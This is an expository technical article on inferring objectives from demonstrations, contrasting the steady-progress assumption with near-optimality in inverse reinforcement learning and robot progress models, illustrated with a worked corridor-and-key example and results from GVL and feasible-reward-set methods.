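# Assuming steady progress when inferring objectives from demonstrations

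## What does it mean to assume that a demonstrator makes steady progress?

People often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down. For example, someone can steer a robot arm through folding a shirt without being able to write a formula that scores every half-folded shirt. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have therefore built methods that infer the aim behind recorded behaviour. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations, and often actions, from a person or machine (the demonstrator) attempting a task. The methods produce a rule that assigns numbers to situations or actions. Engineers use these numbers in place of the demonstrator's real objective to train another machine or check how well it is doing.

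A recording alone does not determine what the demonstrator was trying to do, so every method in this family adds an assumption about how behaviour relates to the objective. One of the simplest is the steady-progress assumption, that things get better as time passes. For example, a shirt should be closer to folded at the end of a video than in the middle, and a person's tenth attempt should be better than their first. The assumption is convenient because every recording already tracks time. But demonstrators drop things, forget steps, experiment and sometimes give up, and then time passes while the task stalls or goes backwards.

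### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), describes a decision maker that acts in discrete time steps. At each step it is in a state, picks an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. The rewards define the goal. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes, so it does best by escaping quickly. A chess program should get +1 for a win and nothing for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

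The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the task. Later rewards often count for less, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, which depends on how one acts from there. In golf, for example, if each stroke gives a reward of −1, the value of the ball's position is minus the number of strokes still to come. In Sutton and Barto's version, the tee has a value of −6 for a player who only ever putts, and a sand trap has a value of minus infinity because no putt gets the ball out. Both values would be higher from the same positions if the player used a better club.

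In a smaller example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The demonstrator starts in cell 2, a key lies in cell 0, and a locked door stands in cell 6. Each step moves one cell left or right and costs 1. Entering cell 0 picks up the key, and entering cell 6 with the key opens the door and ends the task. Moves are deterministic and costs are not discounted. The direct path goes from 2 to 0 and then to 6, which takes 2 + 6 = 8 steps. A demonstrator who forgets the key walks from 2 to 6, goes back to 0 to get it, and then returns to 6, which takes 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 steps.

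The cell number alone is not the state. As Sutton and Barto stress, a state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, and here that means whether the demonstrator holds the key. The direct path crosses cell 2 at the start, when eight steps remain, and again four steps later with the key in hand, when four remain. Under the best possible behaviour, cell *c* is worth −(*c* + 6) without the key and −(6 − *c*) with it. Along the mistaken path the values run like this:

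| Steps taken | Cell | Key in hand? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no | −8 |
| 4 | 6 | no | −12 |
| 8 | 2 | no | −8 |
| 10 | 0 | yes | −6 |
| 14 | 4 | yes | −2 |
| 16 | 6 | yes | 0 |

The demonstrator moves away from the goal for the first four steps and returns over the next four, so halfway through the recording they are exactly where they started.

### Inferring the reward

The corridor example started with a reward and derived the values from it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the steps taken and tries to infer the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They hoped it would help explain how people and animals learn, and help build machines that learn a skill by watching. In their view, a reward function often describes behaviour far more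 compactly than a list of what to do in every state.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations ill-posed, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The degenerate case is a reward that is the same everywhere. In a task that never ends, every behaviour is optimal under that reward, so no demonstration can rule it out. The paper adds that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal.

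Many roboticists now train a progress model instead of searching for a reward that explains behaviour. A progress model scores how far a task has advanced, usually from camera images. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by saying that IRL explains what the demonstrator did, while a progress model rates advancement directly and can rate a robot that behaves quite unlike the demonstrator. Both approaches require some way to interpret the four wasted steps in the corridor, and they tend to rely on different assumptions to do so.

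### Three assumptions that sound alike

One assumption is that, within a single demonstration, the situation at a later moment is better than at an earlier one. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) states that expert demonstrations, "by construction, have values that monotonically increase with time". According to the paper, values should go up and down in a poor demonstration that contains repeated attempts. Many progress models nevertheless learn from time labels, which set progress at frame *t* of a *T*-frame recording to *t*/*T*, so the labels rise whatever the recording shows.

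Another assumption compares whole demonstrations and holds that later attempts are better than earlier ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a mild version of it, in which an observer watches someone who is still learning. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the total reward the learner got. In one of the paper's two models, the learner's estimate of the rewards converges on the truth. In the other, the average regret per step must shrink towards zero in the long run, which is much weaker than requiring each attempt to beat the last. Suppose someone repeatedly picks between the 8-step and the 16-step route, and forgets the key on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. After *n* attempts the total regret is at most 8√*n*, so the average falls towards zero even though the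 person never stops relapsing.

IRL has traditionally assumed near-optimality, meaning that each action is close to the best one for the demonstrator's objective. This assumption does not involve time. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that IRL typically supposes a single optimal demonstrator, and they relax this. They keep a candidate reward if, under that reward, the demonstrator's return falls short of the best achievable return by no more than a declared bound ε. Their method does not need the demonstrations ranked from worse to better, which they present as an advantage over methods that do. Other researchers define near-optimality probabilistically, with an action's probability growing exponentially with its value, so that worse errors are rarer.

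One of these assumptions can hold when another fails. Suppose the same person attempts the corridor three times. On the first attempt she forgets the key and needs 16 steps. On the second she starts towards the door, remembers the key after one step and turns round, for a total of 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 steps. The third takes 8. Each attempt improves on the one before, but the first two contain steps that lost ground, and those steps were not near-optimal either. If an expert instead takes the direct path three times, every action is optimal and value rises throughout each attempt, but there is no improvement from one attempt to the next.

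Value can also rise at every step of a poor route. Suppose that a dry step has a reward of −1 and leaves three more dry steps to the goal, while a step through deep mud has a reward of −5 and leaves two. The starting point has a value of −4. Stepping through the mud raises the value to −2, which looks like excellent progress, but the total reward for that route is −7 instead of the −4 available on the dry route.

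### When good decisions produce rising value

Near-optimality and rising value do coincide in one important class of tasks, and this is probably why people slide from one to the other. The link is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the state that follows. Without chance, and for a demonstrator who takes the best action, it reads

$$V(\text{now}) = \text{reward} + \gamma\, V(\text{next}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\text{next}) = \frac{V(\text{now}) - \text{reward}}{\gamma}.$$

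If the reward is −1 and γ = 1, the next value is the present value plus 1. The values on the direct path through the corridor are therefore −8, −7, −6 and so on up to 0. In this setting, optimal behaviour implies that progress is steady and even linear in time.

Rearranging the equation shows that value rises on an optimal step exactly when the reward for that step is smaller than (1 − γ) times the current value. Step costs satisfy this condition, as does a discounted task with a single prize at the end, where the value grows by a factor of 1/γ per step until the demonstrator collects the prize. Discounting does make the increases unequal, though. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step, the first step of the direct path raises the value by about 0.48 and the last raises it by 1.

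Rewards along the way break the condition. Sutton and Barto illustrate returns with a chain of three steps that each pay +1 before the task ends. Without discounting, the starting state is worth 3, the following states are worth 2 and 1, and the end is worth 0, as the end of a task always is. A demonstrator who follows this chain makes no errors, yet the value falls at every step. The reward already collected plus the value still to come stays at 3. Similarly, as someone picks fruit from a tree, the basket fills and the value of staying at the tree falls. An observer who assumed that later states were better would conclude that the picker's goal was a bare tree.

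Bad luck also breaks steady progress, because when outcomes are random the Bellman equation holds only on average. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. On a high charge it can search or wait. On a low charge it can also go to the charger, and searching becomes risky because a flat battery means a rescue and a penalty of 3. They leave the other quantities open. If a search collects two cans, waiting collects one, each search has an even chance of draining the battery by one level, and γ = 0.9, then the best policy is to search on a high charge and recharge on a low one. The high and low states are then worth about 13.8 and 12.4. Even though the robot acts optimally, half of its searches lower the value from 13.8 to 12.4, and the other half leave it unchanged. The value rises only on the trip to the charger, which earns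 no reward. The job also never ends, so there is no final state to progress toward.

Whether a near-optimal demonstration makes steady progress depends on how near-optimality is measured. Call an action's shortfall the amount by which it falls behind the best action available. In the corridor, each step changes the value by 1 minus the shortfall. Standing still has a shortfall of 1 and leaves the value unchanged. A step the wrong way has a shortfall of 2, because it uses one step and takes another to undo. Limiting every action's shortfall to some amount below 1 therefore guarantees that the value rises, but limiting the total shortfall of the demonstration does not. The four wrong steps on the mistaken path have a total shortfall of 8, which is the difference between 16 steps and 8. An observer who follows Kim and colleagues and allows a total shortfall that large would accept the recording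 despite its detour.

In one sense, every successful recording makes steady progress, because the number of steps the demonstrator has left before succeeding falls by one with each step. On the mistaken path, this count runs 16, 15, 14 and so on down to 0, even while the demonstrator is walking towards a door that will not open. It reflects what this demonstrator went on to do, not how good each position was. Such counts are used in practice. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a robot-control model that learns from its own experience, includes a value function trained to predict minus the number of steps left until success, with a large negative number for episodes that fail.

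Averaging over repeated visits to the same state only partly fixes this. The mistaken path visits cell 2 without the key twice, once with 16 steps to go and once with 8, for an average of 12. The average is also 12 for cell 3 (15 and 9), cell 4 (14 and 10) and cell 5 (13 and 11), and the path visits cell 6 without the key once, with 12 steps to go. A value table built from this one recording is therefore flat at −12 for the first eight steps and shows neither the error nor the recovery. To see either, the observer needs recordings of somebody who does better from those cells, or a separate estimate of what the best behaviour would achieve.

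Ma and colleagues acknowledge that progress equals value only for particular choices of reward. In the corridor, one such choice is a reward of 1 for opening the door and a penalty of 1/8 per step. Value along the direct path then rises evenly from 0 to 1, exactly matching *t*/*T*. But being at the locked door without the key has a value of 1 − 12/8 = −0.5. A progress scale that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal cannot represent a state worse than the start.

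### Mistakes, retries, exploration, sacrifice and failure

A demonstration can depart from steady progress in several ways that everyday language often doesn't distinguish. A mistake is an action that serves the demonstrator's own objective less well than another available action. A retry is a new attempt after a mistake, within the same demonstration. Wang and colleagues collected robot recordings where mistakes include closing the gripper on nothing and dropping the object. They separate episodes without such mistakes from episodes where a mistake occurs and the robot recovers. Both groups end in success, so labeling each recording by its final outcome would not distinguish them.

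Exploration means acting in order to find something out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who samples a range of genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who took the early choices at face value would conclude that the viewer likes romantic comedies. A sacrifice is a deliberate loss, or a step away from the apparent goal, that serves a later gain. The direct path through the corridor begins with a sacrifice, because the first two steps lead away from the door. The value still rises from −8 to −6 over those steps, so they look like a setback only to an observer who measures progress by distance to the door. Failure means that the demonstration ends without achieving the objective, as it would if the demonstrator tried the locked door and then left.

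One recording can fit several of these descriptions. On the 16-step path, for example, the demonstrator may have remembered the key but believed the door was probably unlocked. Going straight to the door takes 4 steps if the belief is right and 16 if it is wrong, while fetching the key first takes 8 either way. If the probability of an unlocked door is *p*, the expected numbers of steps are 16 − 12*p* and 8, so going to the door first is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. For someone who is 90% confident, the starting position has a value of −5.2. The value rises with every step towards the door, then drops to −12 when the handle does not turn. Sutton and Barto note that a state can include being unsure where an object is, or having just been surprised. If the state includes the demonstrator's beliefs, the four steps to the door were a reasonable gamble that failed, not a mistake.

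Or the demonstrator may have had something urgent to leave by the door. Any bonus above 8 for reaching cell 6 within four steps makes the 16-step route the best one, and the eight extra steps are then a sacrifice made for the bonus. A recording that stops after step 4 would show only a failure.

The same difficulty arises outside the toy corridor when a grasp slips. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a cloth-handling episode in which the grip slips, wrinkles return and the cloth visibly gets worse, while the time label keeps increasing. The images don't show whether the demonstrator gripped badly or gripped well and was unlucky, and only a bad grip would count against near-optimality.

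More footage of the same kind does not, in general, remove the ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone is not generally enough to infer both a demonstrator's reward function and how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. A method has to assume the latter or learn it from other data. If we assume strict near-optimality and make no allowance for false beliefs, the 16-step recording implies that the demonstrator wanted to reach the door early. If we instead assume steady progress within the demonstration, standing at the locked door without a key has to be better than standing in cell 2 at the start. This leads to a contradiction at step 8, when the demonstrator is back in cell 2, still without the key, because the same state would have to be better than itself.

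## Does ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assume steady progress?

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not assume steady progress. It assumes that the demonstrator acts near-optimally, whether or not each moment is better than the one before, so it can accommodate a detour that leads to a better outcome. It has trouble with real errors because it can only interpret them as noise or as a sign that the demonstrator wanted the result.

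### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make the observed behaviour optimal. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates their answer as a proposition. Let *R* list the reward of every state. Let *P*<sup>π</sup> hold the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy π, the rule that picks an action in each state, and let *P*<sup>a</sup> hold the same probabilities for someone who always takes action *a*. The policy is optimal if and only if

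$$(P^{\pi}-P^{a})\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. So the condition requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to a state worth at least as much as the state any other action would have led to. The steady-progress assumption compares the value of the next state with the value of the present one, and the inequality contains no such comparison.

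The direct path through the corridor passes. In cell 2 without the key, a step left leads to a value of −7 and a step right to −9, so left is correct even though it leads away from the door. The observer doesn't need to make a special allowance for detours, because computing the values already involves planning the whole trip, including getting the key. The fruit picker whose tree gets barer also passes.

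The mistaken path is harder to fit. A policy of this kind assigns one action to each state, but the demonstrator moves right from cell 2 at the start and left from it eight steps later, without the key both times. Both actions can be optimal only if they tie. With no discounting, a tie means the loop from cell 2 to the door and back has a total reward of zero. No part of the loop can have a positive total, or the demonstrator would do best to repeat that part forever. This leaves only reward functions under which pacing back and forth between cells 2 and 6 without the key loses no reward.

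A more natural explanation needs a richer state, one that also records whether the demonstrator has already been to the locked door. Suppose that each step still costs 1 and that reaching cell 6 without the key earns a bonus *B*, once only. The demonstrator can then be compared at each cell with someone who turns back for the key immediately:

| Cell (no key, bonus not yet earned) | Total if they go on to the door first | Total if they fetch the key now | Bonus needed to justify going on |
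|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *B* − 16 | −8 | 8 |
| 3 | *B* − 15 | −9 | 6 |
| 4 | *B* − 14 | −10 | 4 |
| 5 | *B* − 13 | −11 | 2 |

After the visit to the door, the remaining 12 steps are the shortest way to finish. A bonus of at least 8 therefore makes all 16 steps optimal, though the two paths tie at exactly 8. An observer who assumes that every step is optimal would attribute the forgotten key to a liking for the far end of the corridor.

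### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the demonstrator makes no errors, many rewards satisfy the condition. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Other constant rewards don't have this effect in a task that ends. In the corridor, a constant −1 per step makes it optimal to open the door as soon as possible, while a constant +1 makes it optimal never to open it.

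A less trivial alternative gives the demonstrator a reward of 1 for each step along the shortest route and −3 for each step the wrong way. A wrong step and its correction together total −2, just as they do when the reward is −1 for every step, and the same actions are best in every state. But value now starts at 8 and falls by 1 with each correct step to 0 at the open door, whereas with −1 per step it rises from −8 to 0. The same recording fits both rewards. Further demonstrations of optimal behaviour cannot show which reward is right. Neither can mistakes whose frequency depends on how much value they lose, because the gaps in value between good and bad actions are identical under the two rewards. Even with perfect data, an observer could not use IRL to establish that value had risen.

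Assuming more about the demonstrator can shrink the set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action they never take must then be suboptimal, which rules out the zero reward unless they take every action. The assumption is demanding, but the paper argues that violating it does little harm, since the learned reward still won't make a suboptimal action optimal.

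Ng and Russell instead picked the reward from the set that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as sharply as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) restates this as a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. It maximises the margin between the observed policy and all others and adds a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. Maximising the margin is sensible when the demonstrator is an expert, but it makes the inference worse for the mistaken path with the step costs held fixed. A bonus of 8 leaves a tie, so the optimiser would choose a bonus of 10, which increases the spurious liking for the door.

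### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward and tried to do as well as the demonstrator without it. They supposed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might include whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The return of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

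$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

is the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. If a machine's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its return is within ε of theirs for every set of weights of length at most 1, and that includes the true weights, whatever they are.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. Once the margin is below ε, it mixes the collected policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average feature totals match the demonstrator's. They proved that the number of rounds needed grows slightly faster than the number of features.

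Abbeel and Ng describe the demonstrator as trying to optimise the reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their guarantee does hold when the demonstrator makes errors. But the machine ends up as inefficient as those errors made the demonstrator. Suppose the corridor has two features, the number of steps and whether the door opens, and a limit of 40 steps per run. A demonstrator who always forgets the key has totals of 16 steps and one open door. For any weights that favour opening the door, the best policy either takes 8 steps or delays opening the door until step 40. Running the first policy three times out of four and the second the rest of the time gives an average of 16 steps. This mixture matches the demonstrator's totals and need never repeat the mistake of forgetting the key, but it wastes just as many steps on average.

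Feature totals contain almost no information about time, so a method based on them cannot assume steady progress. Without discounting, shuffling the frames of a recording would not change the totals. Discounting only gives earlier frames more weight.

### Treating errors as noise

Many mixtures of policies can produce the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over paths that matches the totals while showing no other preference, which technically means the one with the highest entropy. For a path ζ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ it has the form

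$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where θ holds the reward weights and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The formula is only approximate when actions have random outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, deals with those properly, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets it out.

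A suboptimal step now lowers the probability of the recording instead of ruling a reward out. If the only feature in the corridor is the number of steps, and every recording shows the 16-step path, the best-fitting penalty is about 0.78 per step. With that penalty, the average route is 16 steps long, as the fit requires. The direct route is still the most likely, with a probability of about 10%, while the recorded route has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The model therefore describes the demonstrator poorly, but the inferred objective is about right, since it penalizes steps and doesn't reward visiting locked doors.

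That depends on leaving the door out of the features, though. Suppose the observer includes a possible bonus *b* for visiting the door without the key, writes *c* for the cost of a step, and considers only the direct path and the mistaken one. The log odds of the mistaken path are then *b* − 8*c*. If the demonstrator forgets the key one time in ten, the observer can learn only from the recordings that *b* − 8*c* is about −2.2. A step cost of 0.27 with no bonus fits as well as a step cost of 1 with a bonus of 5.8. The first pair of values implies a careless demonstrator, and the second implies a fairly careful one who likes the door. Other routes could help separate these explanations, since a careless person should waste steps everywhere. But someone who repeatedly makes the same specific mistake and is otherwise efficient will look like someone with a preference.

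Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the most likely route under their model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method can handle drivers with varied and slightly inefficient habits. It is much weaker evidence about wrong turns and doubling back, because the researchers first discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic". They also limited the comparison to a class of reasonably good paths, partly to exclude cycles like the one in the forgotten-key example.

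### Weighing error against preference

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the noise into individual actions instead of whole paths. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a',R)}}.$$

Here $Q^{*}(s,a,R)$ is the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses how much the observer trusts the demonstrator. At α = 0 the actions are random, and they approach the optimum as α grows. For each reward function, the observer multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded steps, then multiplies the result by the function's prior probability. This gives a distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case in which the observer knows a complete optimal policy, starts from a prior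 that favours rewards near zero, and keeps only the most probable reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that the demonstrator's policy does not change with time or with what they have seen earlier. Because of the second assumption, the order of the recorded state–action pairs does not affect the result.

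In the corridor, a step the wrong way is worse than a step the right way by 2. With α = 1, the demonstrator takes such a step with probability 0.12, and four in a row with probability about 0.0002. If visiting the locked door instead earns a one-off bonus of 10, each of those four steps has probability 0.88, and all four together have probability 0.60. The rest of the recording is equally likely either way, so a single recording favours the bonus by a factor of *e*<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000. To still think the four steps were a mistake, an observer would need prior odds of more than 3,000 to 1 against the bonus. With α = 0.25, the factor is only *e*<sup>2</sup>, about 7.

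The factor is so large because the Boltzmann model treats the four steps as independent errors, when all four followed from a single error, forgetting the key. Such a model will overstate the evidence for a preference whenever one false belief produces a run of wrong actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the related point that Boltzmann choice in itself models only an inability to optimise perfectly, not learning or exploration.

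Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL with imperfect demonstrators. They generated random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and trained a simulated learner on each, stopping it before it reached the best policy. They also used a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. However, the learner came reasonably close to the optimum, so at least for that demonstrator, the test stayed close to the assumption. In another example, an adventure game whose state records whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked, they used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. Such a prior would also assign a lower probability to a bonus confined to one situation at one door.

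### Dropping the optimal demonstrator

The methods above, apart from the original optimality condition, all end by choosing a policy, a reward or a distribution over rewards. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed to postpone the choice and compute the whole set of compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set, as *Offline Inverse RL* recounts. Kim and colleagues build such a set from several demonstrators, each with a declared bound. For demonstrator *k*, let $d_k$ list how often they take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A reward *r* stays in the set if

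$$\max_{d}\; r^{\top}d \;-\; r^{\top}d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k,$$

where the maximum runs over everything it is possible to do in the task and $\epsilon_k$ is that demonstrator's bound. Setting the bound to zero recovers the classical condition. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow.

The corridor illustrates this change if we use plain step totals instead of the paper's discounted and rescaled returns, and treat the door bonus *B* as the only unknown. Under strict optimality, the mistaken path requires *B* ≥ 8, which excludes the true value, *B* = 0. With a declared bound of 8, the path requires only *B* ≥ 0, which allows the true value but also every positive value. Adding a demonstrator who takes the direct path, with a bound of zero, narrows the range to between 0 and 8, because walking away from the door at the start shows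 that a visit is worth no more than eight steps.

The proofs assume consistency, meaning that no declared bound is so tight that it excludes a true reward. If the bound on the mistaken path were 5, the observer would require *B* ≥ 3 and permanently rule out the true reward.

Kim and colleagues then measure how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward still in the set. One theorem limits this shortfall by how closely some mixture of the demonstrators resembles the optimal policy, plus the mixture's average bound. That is reassuring but unsurprising, since it requires demonstrators who are collectively close to optimal. A more interesting theorem drops that requirement. Suppose a reward is bad if the optimal policy would fall short by more than δ under it. The theorem applies if, for each bad reward, there is a correct reference reward and a demonstrator who meets two conditions.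 First, the demonstrator's shortfall under the reference reward is within δ of the declared bound. Second, moving from the reference reward to the bad one raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. Then no bad reward stays in the set, so the optimal policy falls short by at most δ under every remaining reward.

For example, suppose someone starts in cell 5 without the key, ignores the door one step away, fetches the key, and then paces for four unnecessary steps before finishing. They take 15 steps when 11 would do, so they are not close to optimal. But if the observer sets the bound at exactly 4, the pacing accounts for all of it. The demonstrator cannot also have lost anything by passing up a bonus that would have taken two extra steps to collect, which rules out any *B* above 2. A looser bound of 10 would have ruled out only bonuses above 8. Poor demonstrators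 are therefore informative as long as they cover different situations and the observer knows fairly precisely how poor they are.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals. In the harder condition, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not quality. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy baseline only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each handled one of five tools correctly and got the rest wrong. The model scored the optimal solution higher than a slightly flawed one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy baseline. A constant reward would achieve 50%.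 Kim and colleagues explain the baseline's result by noting that likelihood methods give high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and these demonstrators mostly made errors.

The feasible set doesn't remove the older ambiguity, because a constant reward still satisfies every constraint. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be much worse. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), used random actions as the baseline.

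The declared bounds are the larger difficulty. When the true shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs. But in the corridor, declaring a bound of 8 requires already knowing that the recording contains eight wasted steps, which in general cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

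## How do reward models learn that later frames are better?

Progress models usually depend on the order of the frames, because it provides a training target that nobody has to specify by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning can largely work without that order.

### The time label

A time label, *t*/*T*, is a frame's number divided by the total number of frames. In a 200-frame video of someone folding a shirt, frame 50 gets 0.25 and frame 200 gets 1. Nobody has to watch the video, track the shirt's corners or decide what value to give a half-folded shirt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe temporal order as the most common source of fully automatic progress labels. They add that such labels scale well but assume progress is sufficiently correlated with time, and researchers usually apply them only to successful demonstrations.

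Ma and colleagues treat the label as the value of frame *t* in an expert's recording. The label equals that value exactly if finishing gives a reward of 1 and every step gives a reward of −1/*T*. These are the same rewards that made value match progress on the direct path through the corridor.

The trouble is that *T* belongs to the recording and not to the task. On the 8-step path a step costs 1/8, and on the 16-step path it costs 1/16. The two recordings therefore get their labels from two different reward functions, and the same state can end up with very different labels:

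| State | Labels on the direct path | Labels on the mistaken path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Cell 6, no key | never visited | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cell 0, key just picked up | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.44 |

Most progress models learn from these labels by regression, which adjusts the model to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. A model that receives only the current state will at best predict the average in the last column. It would then rate the locked door above the start, although under the best behaviour the door is worth −12 and the start −8. Adding more good demonstrations doesn't fix this, because they never visit the door without the key. The door's average label therefore stays at 0.25, while the start's falls towards 0.

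The alternative is classification, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and trains the model to output a probability for each. For cell 2 without the key, the model would learn to assign a probability of two thirds to the bin at 0 and one third to the bin at 0.5. These probabilities show the disagreement between labels, but most applications need a single number, and averaging over the bins gives 0.17 again.

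### Where the idea came from

Roboticists were using temporal order as a training signal before large vision-language models existed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trace this early work from 2017 onwards, through rewards based on visual similarity and closeness to a goal. In 2021 Lee and colleagues proposed learning goal proximity. As *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) explains, their method gives each state in an expert's recording a value that decays exponentially with distance from the goal, and rewards the learner for changes in that value. It also pushes the values of states the learner visits towards zero. This stops the model from giving high scores to unfamiliar states, but it also discourages the learner from finding a better route than the demonstrator's.

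Counting back from the end avoids part of the problem in the table. Both paths have six steps left when the key is picked up, so if proximity shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each remaining step, that moment gets 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53, on both.

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP), which followed in 2022, applied the idea to image representations. It learns to encode images so that the distance between the current image and a picture of the goal reflects how hard the goal is to reach from there. The distance can then serve as a reward for tasks the model was not trained on.

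### Generative Value Learning

Ma and colleagues tried to estimate progress without training a model. In their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), a vision-language model receives 30 frames from a video and a description of the task, then estimates a completion percentage for each frame. When the frames were in chronological order, the model they used, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to return steadily rising percentages regardless of the quality of the attempt. They hypothesize that such models train on ordered video, so the order itself becomes a cue.

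GVL therefore shuffles the frames. It still gives the model the true first frame as an anchor, because many videos are just as plausible backwards and it may otherwise be impossible to tell which end is the start. The model produces its answers one at a time, with all the frames and its earlier answers as input, which helps keep the percentages consistent.

Ma and colleagues introduced Value-Order Correlation (VOC) to score the results. It is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in time. VOC is 1 if the values rise at every frame, −1 if they fall at every frame, and around 0 if they are unrelated to time. It depends only on the ranking, so a curve that rises steeply at first scores as well as a straight line.

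GVL had an average VOC of 0.74 on RT-1, a large collection of robot demonstrations. When the model received one frame at a time instead of all the frames together, its score on a subset of that data was −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, its median VOC was 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example with the correct time labels. Examples of a human doing the task instead of a robot also helped.

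### What VOC measures

Ma and colleagues use VOC to grade both models and data. To grade a model, they run it on expert demonstrations and expect a high score, assuming that values rise over an expert demonstration. To grade data, they keep the model fixed and expect poor demonstrations to score low, assuming that repeated attempts produce many similar-looking frames whose values do not rise steadily. Grading a model this way assumes the demonstrations are good, and grading data assumes the model is accurate, so a low score could be due to either the model or the demonstration.

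Ma and colleagues' own results show that a low VOC can have different causes. DROID, a large set of household demonstrations, had an average VOC of −0.01. When they inspected low-scoring recordings, many had poor camera angles or hid the arm or objects from view. The low scores reflected a real problem with the filming, but not necessarily with the demonstrators. RoboNet, which contains a lot of scripted or random arm movement, scored −0.85. Movement without any direction should score near zero, so something else must have made the predicted values fall over time.

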